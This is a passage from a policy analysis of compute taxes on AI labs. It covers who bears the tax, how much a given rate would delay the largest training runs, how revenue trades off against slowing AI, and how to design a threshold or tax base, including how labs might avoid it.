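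Recovering the tax from customers restores the lab's budget, but it doesn't necessarily make a bigger run worthwhile again. Suppose the lab could add $1 billion of compute to its next run and expects the better model to earn an extra $1.05 billion after serving costs. A 10% tax raises the cost of the addition to $1.1 billion, so the lab drops it. Collecting another $500 million from customers of its existing models doesn't change that decision, because the addition would still lose $50 million. The lab would go ahead only if the tax also raised the better model's extra earnings by about 5% or more, perhaps because every rival had raised its prices too.

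That lab sizes its runs by their expected return. A lab that instead spends whatever it can raise on research would put the recovered $500 million back into training, so passing the tax on does weaken its effect on that lab's training. If chips are so scarce that a lab would train on any it could get, the higher cost and the recovered money may both make little difference.

### Four places the burden could settle

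In the table, the tax applies to all AI compute, for both training and inference. Each effect is relative to what would have happened without the tax.

| Who ends up paying | Largest run now | Later research budgets | Chip capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers absorb the tax | Unchanged, because compute costs labs the same | Little change, unless suppliers invest less in labs | Lower after some years if new capacity no longer earns enough |
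| Labs pay and can't recover it | Smaller or later, if the lab can still change it | Lower, unless investors fill the gap | Lower, unless other buyers take the chips |
| Labs recover it from customers who barely cut their use | Nearly unchanged if money limits the run, smaller if expected returns do | Nearly unchanged | Nearly unchanged |
| Labs raise prices and lose sales | Smaller because compute costs more, unless idle inference chips go into training | Lower, because revenue falls | Lower, because labs need fewer chips to serve customers |

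When suppliers absorb the tax, chip capacity falls only if the tax exceeds their economic rent and makes some new projects not worth building.

Something like this happened in early 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that server makers raised their prices by much more than their own costs had risen, and that some data-centre operators delayed or abandoned projects as a result. They did so even though rents for AI chips were rising. But Nvidia could sell everything it made, so the servers that one operator turned down probably went to another. The episode is better evidence that higher costs stop individual projects than that they reduce the total number of servers bought.

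Labs that can't pass the tax on have little profit to pay it from. Ramzanali describes OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as unprofitable, so the tax would have to come out of research spending or investors' money. How much a lab cuts its next run depends partly on whether the tax arrives before the lab has committed to the chip time. Faivre and Cen say that a tax meant to change behaviour should fall on a quantity the company can still reduce, and a lab can't reduce chip time under a contract it can't cancel.

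A lab can also choose what to cut. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs take up a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. A lab with that split could use 9% less compute overall by cutting everything else by 10%, and its next model would still arrive on schedule. But Calero expects most algorithmic progress, meaning ways to get the same capability from less compute, to come from the work the lab had cut. If that is right, the cuts would set back later models.

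Lost sales also take time to affect training. Revenue attracts investment, investment pays for research, and research produces models that bring in more revenue. Calero says lower revenue slows this loop, though only indirectly. Over several years, weaker demand could also slow hardware progress, because chipmakers improve by producing in volume. Calero isn't confident about this, since demand could weaken and still exceed supply.

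In the short term, lost sales could make the largest training run bigger. Suppose a lab has a fixed contract for 1,000 blocks of chip time and uses 600 to serve customers and 400 for research. Higher prices cut customers' use by 10%, which frees 60 blocks. The lab must pay for those blocks anyway, so it might move them to research, which would then have 15% more compute. A tax on inference alone would strengthen this effect, because the lab would owe no tax on the blocks it moved.

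### The tax as a fee on users

The argument that pass-through makes the tax ineffective starts with customers who gain far more from AI than they pay for it. SemiAnalysis argues that AI tools can return five to ten times their cost, and calls the demand behind chip rents "relatively inelastic (for now)". A customer who gets $5 of value from $1 of tokens will still buy them at $1.10. If every leading lab owes the tax, none can win customers by leaving it out of the price. Customers would then cover the tax, and the labs' research budgets would stay about the same.

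No lab has much reason to shrink its run in the meantime, because customers soon move to better models and a lab that economised alone would lose revenue to rivals that didn't. Hospitals, banks and students would then pay the tax while labs continued to race each other. Calero adds that a tax set at a constant rate slows training less over time, because labs become willing to pay more for compute as their algorithms and products improve.

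Some advocates of AI taxes would be content with a weaker effect on training. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax that exempts business customers, partly to avoid discouraging investment in AI infrastructure. They aim to protect public revenue and living standards as AI replaces workers. Their concern about pass-through is that higher prices may exclude people who can only just afford AI.

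A fee on use could even favour larger models. *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, written in the GPT-4 era, responds to a proposal to tax each call that software makes to a language model. A one-cent charge would triple the cost of a half-cent call to a small model, but add only 10% to the cost of a ten-cent call to a large one. Developers would have a reason to replace several cheap calls with one expensive call, and labs would have a reason to build models that could handle it. A tax set as a percentage of the price wouldn't cause this shift.

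The evidence that customers will pay almost anything for compute is weaker than it looks. SemiAnalysis mainly cites the rent on Nvidia's H100 chip under one-year contracts, which rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and providers were still sold out. But buyers paid more because new uses of AI had increased demand, and a tax would raise the price without increasing demand. The largest labs also mostly sign contracts for four or five years, so one-year rents mainly reflect what other buyers will pay.

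A tax could still reduce demand even if the average return is five to ten times cost. It removes the uses that were barely worth paying for, such as leaving an AI agent to run overnight on the off chance that it finds something. How much demand would fall depends on how many uses are like that, which we can't infer from the average.

### Higher prices as part of the remedy

Faivre and Cen argue that passing a tax on doesn't mean the tax has failed. A company taxed on a harmful activity can do less of it, replace it with something less harmful, or raise its prices, and they note that it may do all three at once. Under a tax on the electricity used for AI, for example, a developer might design its models to give shorter answers, switch part of its system to a more efficient algorithm, or charge more for access.

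When a developer passes the tax on through higher prices, the taxed activity can still fall because customers use less. The developer then has a reason to look for a cheaper, less heavily taxed way of working to win back those customers.

This argument is convincing for electricity, because each request a customer doesn't send saves some power, but less so for training. The computation that produced the model is already done by the time customers use it, so sending fewer requests can affect only the next run, by reducing the lab's revenue or the future sales it expects.

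Faivre and Cen count substitution as progress only when it reduces harm overall and doesn't just move it outside the tax. A lab that learns to train an equally capable model with half the compute cuts its electricity use and its tax bill, but any harm that comes from the model's capabilities is as great as before.

Faivre and Cen's criteria for where to tax fit this distinction. They think taxing close to the customer is more natural when harm grows with use, demand responds to price, and customers have less harmful alternatives. They say a government should tax production directly when the harm arises there and is hard to reverse. One of their examples is the "mere fact that a large model is being trained".

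On that reasoning, someone who fears the largest runs should tax those runs rather than the tokens the models generate later. Labs could still recover some of the money from customers, but each extra hour of training would cost more no matter how much customers paid. Faivre and Cen acknowledge that a company might treat even this tax as a fee for permission to continue, and they consider that risk especially serious when the harm is irreversible, as with unsafe AI development.

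### Why a pass-through figure isn't enough

Two very different markets could each pass only 20% of a compute tax on to the labs, according to the formulas for competitive markets.

| | Scarce compute | Price-sensitive labs |
|---|---|---|
| Supply elasticity | 0.1 | 1 |
| Labs' demand elasticity | 0.4 | 4 |
| Pass-through to labs | 20% | 20% |
| Fall in compute from a 10% tax | 0.8% | 8% |

Providers bear most of the tax in both markets. They can't easily reduce what they supply in the market with scarce compute, and labs in the other market would leave if the price rose much. Pass-through is the same, but compute falls ten times as far in the second market. In the earlier chain of chipmaker and AI company, by contrast, pass-through varied widely while sales always fell by 10%.

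Token prices are just as hard to interpret. They might rise because customers are willing to pay more, in which case training continues much as before, or because a training tax has driven a lab out of the market, which would mean less training.

A better measure is the percentage change in the compute used in the largest runs for each 1% of tax, compared with what labs would have used without it. Three things determine most of that change in the short run:

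- how much the price of research compute rises for labs
- how much less research compute they use when its price rises
- how much of the cut comes out of the largest run

Suppose, using invented figures, that labs face 80% of a 10% tax, so the price they pay for compute rises by 8%. If they cut research compute by 0.5% for each 1% increase in price, it falls by 4%. If they also protect their flagship models, so that the largest run shrinks by half as much, that run shrinks by 2%. This calculation doesn't include how much of the tax labs pass on to customers. That matters when the money recovered from customers changes how much labs can spend, and later when lost sales reduce their budgets.

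Irwin and colleagues list cost pass-through among the open research questions about token taxes. They want to know how strongly businesses that use a lot of AI respond to its price, and how elastic consumer demand is for services where AI has replaced workers, such as customer support. They suggest using agent-based models, which simulate interactions among many individual buyers and companies. Good answers would show how much of a tax labs could recover from customers. To predict the effect on training, a researcher would also need to know how labs respond to the price of their own compute.

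### When a tax can both raise money and slow AI

The conflict that Gordon and Patel of the Tax Policy Center see between revenue and restraint depends on the tax rate. In the earlier market for cloud compute, each $1 of tax removes six of the 1,000 blocks that labs rent every day. If that pattern held at any tax rate, the results would be:

| Tax per block | Blocks rented per day | Tax revenue per day |
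|---|---|---|
| $10 | 940 | $9,400 |
| $50 | 700 | $35,000 |
| $83 | 502 | $41,666 |
| $117 | 298 | $34,866 |
| $167 | 0 | $0 |

Up to about $83, a higher tax raises more money and removes more compute. Beyond that point, the government has to give up revenue to slow AI further. Taxes of $50 and $117 raise almost the same amount, but the higher one leaves less than half as much compute. Gordon and Patel are right that no single rate can maximize both revenue and the slowdown in AI, but a moderate tax can achieve a fair amount of each.

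If demand and supply both doubled the next year, the $50 tax would raise $70,000 a day, and labs would still rent 30% fewer blocks than they would without it. If that growth continued, a finance ministry could collect more every year from a tax that was still slowing AI.

The tax raises revenue but does little to restrain training when suppliers with fixed output absorb it, or when customers pay it and barely cut their use. Steady receipts are therefore a warning sign that the tax may be doing little to restrain training, although growth can also keep receipts high.

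The economic loss from a tax grows with the square of its rate, as Brian Albrecht stresses in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*. In the cloud example, a $10 tax removes 60 blocks that would have been worth $300 more to labs and providers than they cost to supply. A $20 tax removes 120 blocks and destroys $1,200 of value, four times as much. All of that is waste if the only goal is revenue, but anyone who thinks the lost computing would have endangered other people should subtract the harm avoided.

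The Cato Institute (2026) objects that the base for taxes on AI capital is "too small and too elastic" to raise much money. The tax would still slow AI if labs responded by training less. But if only the United States taxed compute, Albrecht expects that labs would train their models abroad instead, in places with cheap power and lighter taxes, such as Canada or the Gulf. The government would then lose the revenue, and the runs would go ahead anyway. American tax receipts would fall either way, so officials would need to track compute abroad to find out which had happened.

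## How far would a given tax rate shrink or delay the largest runs?

If labs kept spending the same amount, a tax that doubled the price they pay for compute would delay the largest training runs by about five months. A 10% price rise would delay them by about three weeks. Both figures depend on how strongly labs respond to the price of compute, which nobody has measured directly.

### A formula for the delay

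Let r be the rise in the price labs pay, so that r = 0.25 for a 25% rise. This is usually less than the tax rate, because suppliers may absorb part of the tax. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, has the unit cost of compute rising with worldwide investment, so a tax that reduced demand would also lower the pre-tax price a little. Let e be the labs' elasticity of demand for training compute, and assume it is the same at every price. Then:

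compute with the tax = compute without the tax × (1 + r)^(−e)

A lab with a fixed dollar budget has an elasticity of exactly 1. After a 25% price rise, it can buy 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80%, of the compute it would otherwise have bought.

The largest runs grow every year, so a taxed lab eventually carries out a run as large as the one it had to give up. If runs grow g-fold a year, they grow by a factor of g^d in d years. The delay is the value of d at which g^d = (1 + r)^e. With ln for the natural logarithm, that gives:

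delay in years = e × ln(1 + r) ÷ ln(g)

OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so g = 4 is a reasonable starting point. The largest runs have grown faster, with training compute for frontier language models rising fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November.

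| Rise in the price labs pay | Fall in compute (e = 1) | Delay (e = 1, g = 4) | Delay (e = 1, g = 5) | Delay (e = 0.3, g = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 0.8 months | 0.7 months | 0.2 months |
| 25% | 20% | 1.9 months | 1.7 months | 0.5 months |
| 50% | 33% | 3.5 months | 3.0 months | 0.9 months |
| 100% | 50% | 6.0 months | 5.2 months | 1.6 months |

If e is 0.3, doubling the price delays runs by only 1.8 months, even at the slower growth rate. With fixed budgets and fivefold growth, the price would have to rise fivefold to delay them by a year.

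The levies now in force or before Congress are far smaller than that. A 3% revenue tax like the one Senator Wyden's staff have in mind would delay the largest runs by about a week if cloud providers passed it on in full. If servers make up half the cost of rented compute, a 25% tariff on all AI servers, with no exemptions, would raise the price of that compute by 12.5% and delay the largest runs by a little under a month.

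The growth rate is uncertain too. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold a year, which implies that doubling the price would delay the largest runs by 4.6 to 6.0 months. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that data on training compute have been scarce since 2024, so the trend rests largely on older models.

Growth may also slow. Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the increase in scale since 2018, and Epoch AI expects runs to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If labs didn't make up for this with more chips, growth would drop to about 3.6-fold a year, and a doubled price would delay the largest runs by six and a half months.

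The leading labs' computing power can't grow faster than the world's supply indefinitely. Epoch AI calculates that if Anthropic and OpenAI together had a fifth of the world's AI compute and quadrupled it each year while the total tripled, they would be using about 80% within five years. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If growth in the largest runs slowed to that pace, doubling the price of compute would delay them by nine months.

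### How strongly do labs respond to price?

No one has directly estimated e for frontier labs. The published figures differ, and most are assumptions about AI users. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) assumes an elasticity between 0.2 and 0.7 for all AI computing, on the grounds that compute and electricity are a small part of what AI services are worth. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) assumes an elasticity above 1 for inference, because lower prices make new uses worthwhile. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens bought through the OpenRouter marketplace, describes customers' demand as inelastic overall, although hobbyists favor cheap models. A lab deciding how large to make its next model is in a different position from these buyers.

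The rise in chip rents in early 2026 doesn't give a reliable estimate of e, because demand from Anthropic and OpenAI most likely caused the rise, according to Epoch AI. To measure e, an economist would need a price change that the labs' own demand hadn't caused.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) comes closest to answering this question. It uses 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research compute and staff, which is the percentage change in the ratio of compute to staff when their relative price changes by 1%. The simpler estimate is 2.58, which means labs readily replace one with the other. A second estimate, which assumes that larger frontier models require larger experiments, is indistinguishable from zero.

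A standard formula converts these results into a rough value of e. If the total research budget is fixed and compute accounts for a share s of it, then:

e = s + (1 − s) × elasticity of substitution

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. Setting s at two-thirds gives an e of about 1.5 in the first model and 0.7 in the second. A 25% price rise would then delay the largest runs by one to two and a half months.

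That range is narrower than the evidence justifies. Whitfill and Wu had no separate headcount for researchers, and they assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every lab in every year. Compute also became cheaper while labs were scaling up for other reasons, so the effect of price is hard to isolate.

### Returns to scale and rivalry

Theory gives some reasons to expect an elasticity near 1 even without a fixed budget. Measured capability has risen by roughly equal steps for each tenfold increase in training compute, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as close to log-linear. If each step is worth the same amount of money to a lab, then so is each 1% increase in compute. The lab will add compute until another 1% costs as much as it earns, so its total spending stays the same whatever the price per chip-hour.

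If each doubling of a run's compute adds more to the model's earnings than the one before, e is above 1. For example, if each doubling raised earnings by 20%, e would be about 1.4.

A tax on compute can still lead labs in a race to buy less of it, although rivalry is often given as a reason to think they will ignore price. Each lab needs more compute than its rivals, but the tax makes compute more expensive for all of them. In a simple contest, four equal labs compete for a prize worth $100 billion, and each lab's chance of winning is its share of the total compute. The most profitable amount for each to spend is $18.75 billion, whatever the price of compute. If the price doubles, each lab buys half as much and still has a one-in-four chance of winning, so e is 1 even though competition makes the labs spend a great deal.

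The result changes if labs believe that a model needs some minimum amount of compute to be worth releasing. They would then pay almost any price they could afford to reach that minimum, so e would be close to zero until they could no longer afford it. A lab would also be reluctant to cut back if an important rival didn't owe the tax.

### Limits on money and contracts

After a price rise, a lab can buy the compute it planned only if it finds more money. Suppose it has $10 billion for research compute and the price goes up by 25%. It then needs another $2.5 billion. If investors provide only $1 billion, it buys 12% less compute than planned, an elasticity of about 0.6.

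Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent research. At those rates, a 25% budget increase equals about two months of ordinary growth.

It is harder to say whether investors would provide the money. Cunningham and colleagues report that outside investment, rather than revenue, pays for most of what labs spend. They list how labs' financing costs respond to better models among the missing data. Investors might treat a tax as one more cost of competing, or they might expect lower profits and invest less. In the second case, labs' budgets would shrink as compute became more expensive, and e would be above 1.

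Funding limits get tighter as runs grow. Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, estimated that a private company could spend at most tens of billions of dollars on a training run. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, so a $1 billion run today would be followed by one costing about $43 billion three years later. A lab that has already raised all the money it can has to buy less compute to pay the tax.

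Contracts have the opposite effect in the first year or two. Suppose the lab with $10 billion has already committed $7 billion to capacity it can't cancel, and a 25% tax applies to everything. If it can pay the tax on the committed part from cash reserves, it cuts back only on the other $3 billion, so its compute falls by 6% and e is about 0.3. If it has no reserves, it has to spend $8.75 billion of its budget on the committed part, and the remaining $1.25 billion buys a third of the flexible capacity it had planned. Its compute then falls by 20%, as it would without the contracts, but nearly all the disruption is to work it hadn't yet contracted for.

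### Could a lab protect its largest run?

The calculation so far assumes that the largest run shrinks as much as the rest of a lab's research compute. But Denain and Wu estimate that final runs take up only a tenth of that compute, which would leave a lab plenty of other work to cut.

The evidence that final runs take about a tenth of spending is thin. For OpenAI, it comes from an estimate that about $500 million of $5 billion went to final runs in 2024. The other two companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, each spent less than a twentieth as much as OpenAI. Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of those two companies' final runs by assuming chip rental prices and how fully the chips were used. MiniMax's share falls from 23% to about 12% without its Hailuo video models. All these figures measure spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation.

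Final runs' share of compute may also have changed since 2024. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference, in which AI systems write code for the company's researchers, had grown 100-fold in six months. If this use has displaced final runs, their share may now be less than a tenth.

Labs use experiments to find more efficient algorithms, so cutting experiments slows algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) provides a model that can be used to estimate by how much. In the model, a system's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, which improves faster when labs devote more compute to experiments.

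Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year, algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, and doubling the compute for experiments doubles the rate of improvement. A lab has 100 units of research compute, with 10 for its final run and 90 for experiments. The price of compute then doubles, so the lab's budget buys only 50 units. The lab can halve both, or keep the final run at 10 units and cut experiments to 40.

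| Time since the price doubled | Delay in capability if the lab halves everything | Delay if it protects the final run |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 3.1 months | None |
| One year | 4.6 months | 1.8 months |
| Many years | 5.2 months | 2.5 months |

Protecting the largest run eliminates the delay at first but eventually only halves it. Someone who measured only the size of that run would conclude that the tax had no effect, even though the lab's models were more than two months behind. The calculation assumes that only experiments limit the pace of discovery. If researchers' time or ideas from other labs also matter, the delay in the last column would be shorter.

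Labs could also take compute from inference, but a lab with margins as high as Anthropic's would probably cut experiments or free accounts before turning away paying customers.

A smaller run doesn't necessarily produce a weaker model. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, OpenAI used less compute to pretrain GPT-5 than to pretrain its predecessor. Pretraining is the initial stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data. A tax on only very large runs could encourage more decisions like this one, in which case it would delay capability by less than the run sizes suggest.

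### A later curve or a flatter one?

In the formula, a constant tax shrinks every run by the same percentage without changing the growth rate, so the curve of run size over time shifts to the right. One commenter on *Updating my AI timelines*, a forum post from the early days of ChatGPT, estimated that a worldwide 100% surtax on AI chips would delay advanced AI by "only months". Another pointed out that the slope of the curve wouldn't change, and a third thought a few months would still be helpful.

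In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, Felipe Calero argues that society may learn most about a danger when AI is close to being able to cause it, and wants that period to last as long as possible. A flatter curve would lengthen the period, while moving the curve to the right would only delay it.

Over several years, even a modest fall in the growth rate matters more than a large one-off price rise.

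| Years since the tax began | Delay if the price doubles and growth stays fivefold | Delay if growth falls from fivefold to fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 months | 1.7 months |
| 3 | 5.2 months | 5.0 months |
| 5 | 5.2 months | 8.3 months |

Whitfill and colleagues forecast AI time horizons, the length of task (in skilled human time) that a system can complete with a given reliability. In their model, if compute grows half as fast, time horizons take twice as long to double. Under OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, AI systems that complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Both dates look too late, because the evaluation group METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with seven months in the data behind the forecast. But a delay of several years is far longer than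 any one-off price rise in the earlier table would cause.

A constant tax could slow the growth of the largest runs if labs pay for each run with what they earned from the last. Suppose a lab has no other money and its earnings are proportional to the compute in its latest model, so that its runs grow fivefold a year without a tax. If the tax raises the price of compute by 10%, the lab can buy 9% less with each year's earnings, and growth falls to about 4.5-fold a year. After three years, its largest run is 25% smaller than it would have been without the tax, compared with 9% smaller if the tax had not also reduced its earnings.

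The effect is weaker if earnings rise more slowly than compute. If 10% more compute raises earnings by only about 5%, the gap between taxed and untaxed runs widens for a few years and then settles at about 17%. The largest runs grow more slowly during those years, then return to their untaxed growth rate, so the lasting effect is only a longer delay.

Real labs also have investors, who can make up for lost earnings. Anthropic's revenue now exceeds its compute bill, so it is closer to the lab in this example than most labs were a few years ago. But if its customers covered the cost of the tax, the tax would have little effect on what it could reinvest.

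AI systems that help with research create a similar loop, because a weaker model this year means slower research next year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of this loop using Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. Progress would accelerate without any growth in compute if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate is 9%, and rising. At 9%, the loop would magnify a tax's effect on later models, but only up to a limit. Above 15%, labs could keep accelerating with the compute they already had, so slowing the growth of compute would not be enough to stop them.

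A tax could also slow the growth of the largest runs by weakening demand for chips, which would slow hardware progress. The performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. If a tax reduced that rate to 40% and labs' budgets grew as before, the delay would increase by about half a month every year. Even a slowdown of that size is unlikely during the current chip shortage.

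If a government repeals the tax, the largest runs can temporarily grow faster than they would have without one. Say the largest run would have used 100 units of compute this year and 500 next year. A tax that doubles the price of compute holds it to 50 units this year. If the government then repeals the tax and the lab has the same budget it would have had without the tax, it can buy 500 units next year, a tenfold increase rather than a fivefold one. Calero warns that such a rebound could leave less time to prepare if it came just as AI was becoming dangerous.

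### Cheaper chips and better algorithms

Under a fixed tax rate, falling costs soon bring the price of compute back to its pre-tax level, though it remains higher than it would be without the tax. If chips keep improving by 49% a year, this takes 21 months for a tax that doubles the price per operation. The cost of reaching a given capability falls faster because algorithms also improve. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for the same result falls to a third or even a tenth each year. At the slower of those rates, combined with the improvement in chips, the cost of training a model as capable as today's would return to its pre-tax level in under six months.

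A percentage tax keeps runs smaller than they would be without it, but the largest runs soon pass any size a government might want to prevent.

In 2024, Scharre described a much harsher restriction, American export controls that limit developers to older chips. He projected that these developers would face a roughly tenfold cost penalty by 2027 but could still match frontier models after two to three years. The formula gives a similar delay of just under two years for a tenfold price, assuming a fixed budget and runs that double every seven months, the growth rate Scharre used.

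To keep the largest runs from growing, a government would need a cap or a tax rate that rose continually. If budgets stayed fixed, the tax would have to raise the price enough to offset the growth from cheaper chips. If budgets kept growing as they do now, the tax would have to raise the price fivefold every year, which means a rate of 400% after one year and 2,400% after two.

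## Which design choices would keep the burden on the largest runs?

Most of the revenue from a general tax on AI chips would come from computing unrelated to large training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the labs inside Google and Meta used roughly another 15%. Everyone else used the rest, for work such as smaller language models, image generators and biology. In mid-2025, Meta was using about half of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements its users see.

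The labs also use much of their compute to serve customers. Suppose they use 40% of the world's AI compute and half of that goes to research, as it did at OpenAI in 2025. Suppose final training runs take up a tenth of research compute, as Denain and Wu estimate for OpenAI. Out of every $100 that a general tax raised, about $20 would come from the labs' research, including only $2 from final runs.

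A general tax can still make the largest run more expensive. If suppliers pass on a 10% chip tax in full, compute for that run costs 10% more, just as it would under a 10% tax on large runs alone. But $98 of every $100 it raises comes from computing that nobody meant to slow. Someone who mainly wants revenue may not mind. Bayesian Investor (2026), a blogger whose idea of taxing AI hardware Albrecht attacked, concedes that the tax would do significant economic damage, but has in mind a government that has nearly exhausted its other taxes and risks a debt spiral.

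### How a narrow base changes who pays

In the earlier example of fixed capacity, cloud providers absorbed the whole tax because they had no untaxed customers to rent to. If the tax covers only large training runs, a provider can rent the same chips to another customer at almost the old price. It then has little reason to give a discount to a lab doing a large run, so the lab bears nearly all of the tax.

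The table applies the earlier pass-through formula, assuming a fixed supply of compute. It uses invented demand elasticities of 1 for the taxed computing and 0.5 for everything else.

| What the government taxes | Share of world compute | Part of the tax the user bears | Fall in taxed computing from a 10% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI computing | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Everything the five labs do | 40% | 43% | 4.3% |
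| The labs' research | 20% | 67% | 6.7% |
| Final training runs | 2% | 96% | 9.6% |

With supply fixed, taxed users can get chips only when other users give them up. The supply elasticity they face is therefore 0.5 times the ratio of untaxed to taxed compute. For final runs, this elasticity is 0.5 × 98 ÷ 2, or 24.5. The pass-through is then 24.5 ÷ 25.5, or about 96%.

The differences shrink over the years as suppliers expand. They also shrink if Nvidia is charging less than buyers would pay, since it could then pass on a general tax too. But while chips are scarce, a narrow tax on the labs' training has another advantage, because it can't drive other buyers away and leave the labs with more chips than before, as a general tax did in the earlier example of a queue for chips.

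### Five possible bases

Taxes on chips and data-centre use cover training and much else, while token taxes mostly don't cover training. The two remaining tax bases, single training runs above some size and a company's total research compute, are aimed at the development of new models.

A tax on single runs is the most precise option, but it can miss progress. Although GPT-5 used a smaller training run than its predecessor, OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A tax on single runs would have charged OpenAI less for GPT-5 than for its predecessor.

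A tax on research compute would have covered that growth. It also falls most heavily on the leaders, which have to test many ideas at scale. A company with a $1 billion final run would spend $10 billion on research compute in total at OpenAI's ratio, and about $4.3 billion at MiniMax's ratio of 23%.

| Base | Computing it covers | Who else pays | Easiest way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | All AI work | Every buyer of AI chips | Install the chips abroad |
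| Data-centre use | AI work and often ordinary computing | Websites, banks, shops | Build abroad |
| Tokens | Mainly inference | The labs' customers | Run an open-weight model privately |
| Single runs above a threshold | The largest runs | Hardly anyone | Stop at the threshold or divide the run |
| Total research compute | Large runs and experiments | Smaller AI companies, unless exempt | Call research inference |

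### A flat tax and a threshold

An invented example shows how much a threshold can concentrate a tax. AI companies use 1,000 units of compute a year for research and training, at $10 million a unit. One company plans a run of 200 units, and no other run exceeds 100. Companies add compute until the next unit costs more than it is worth to them, and their elasticity of demand for compute is 1. The government wants to raise $150 million.

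| | Flat tax on every unit | Tax on units above 100 in a single run |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | About 1.5% | 25% |
| Price of the largest run's last unit | $10.15 million | $12.5 million |
| Size of the largest run | 197 units | 160 units |
| Tax on the largest run | $30 million | $150 million |
| Tax on all other computing | $120 million | $0 |

The revenue is the same, but the largest run shrinks by 20% instead of 1.5%. A 60% tax above the threshold would also raise $150 million, from a run of only 125 units. No rate could raise much more than $170 million, so a finance ministry would soon want a wider tax base.

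The threshold is less effective against a lab that spends a fixed budget. With $2 billion, the lab buys its first 100 units untaxed for $1 billion and another 80 taxed units with the rest. Its run shrinks by only 10% because the exemption saves it $250 million.

### Staying below the threshold

Some companies would stop at exactly 100 units. In the example, that includes any company that would otherwise have used between 100 and 125.

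The effect is much stronger if a run that passes 100 units owes tax on every unit, including the first. Going from 100 units to 101 would then cost about $250 million in tax. If each doubling of compute is worth the same to the company that planned 200 units, it would do better to stop at 100 than to train with 160 and pay tax on all of them. Its run would be half the planned size, and the government would collect nothing from it. Faivre and Cen list such jumps in behaviour among the distortions that a badly designed tax can cause. Someone who wants smaller runs would welcome this jump, provided the company actually trains less and doesn't only rearrange its accounts.

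If the tax applied only to runs above 100 units of compute, a developer could avoid it by training a model with 99 units, declaring it finished, and using it as the starting point for a "new" run of another 99. The developer could also do more fine-tuning and other work after the main run. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, many such methods improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase, while using far less compute. Estimates of training compute usually leave this work out.

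The EU's AI Act uses a broader definition that adds up the compute for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material that a model writes). A tax could use the same definition and also count the compute a new model inherits from older ones. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 did part of this by treating a model as new if a developer fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

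If the threshold applies to a company's total research compute, a company could get under it by splitting into smaller companies, but not by splitting a run. Calero says a government would have to prevent this or count the compute of related companies together. Two independent companies that each did half the research would be harder to challenge, though neither could train as large a model as the original company could without using the other's chips.

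A fixed threshold also goes out of date in two ways. With runs growing fivefold a year, a lab that trains with 20 units today will use 100 next year, so the tax spreads to companies well behind the leaders. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed to train an equally capable model. Raising the threshold would spare the followers but exempt more powerful models. Some researchers would count "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms, but they haven't agreed on how to calculate it.

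### When research looks like inference

If research compute carries a 25% tax and inference carries none, a lab saves $250 million by relabelling $1 billion of research as inference. In some cases the new label would be partly accurate, because running an agent that writes code for the next training run is both research and inference. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month.

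Calero would count compute as research if the company controls it and the results help its research in some way. This definition covers the coding agents. Read literally, it might also cover a customer's chatbot conversation if the company later trains on the transcript, so a tax law would need a narrower test.

An inspector could start with a lab's total compute and subtract what it needed to serve its customers. Billing records show how many tokens the lab sold, and cloud providers already record chip-hours for their own invoices. A lab that claimed far more inference than its customers had used would have to explain the difference. Smaller experiments might still go undetected, but a single run that occupies a huge cluster for months is much harder to disguise. This is one reason Calero would also limit individual runs.

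A tax at the same rate on research and inference would remove any reason to relabel, but customers would then share the burden.

### Moving the run abroad

*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, argues that an American compute tax would not slow AI worldwide and would only send investment abroad. It lists Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as countries that companies are already considering or that want their business. Albrecht expects labs to leave too.

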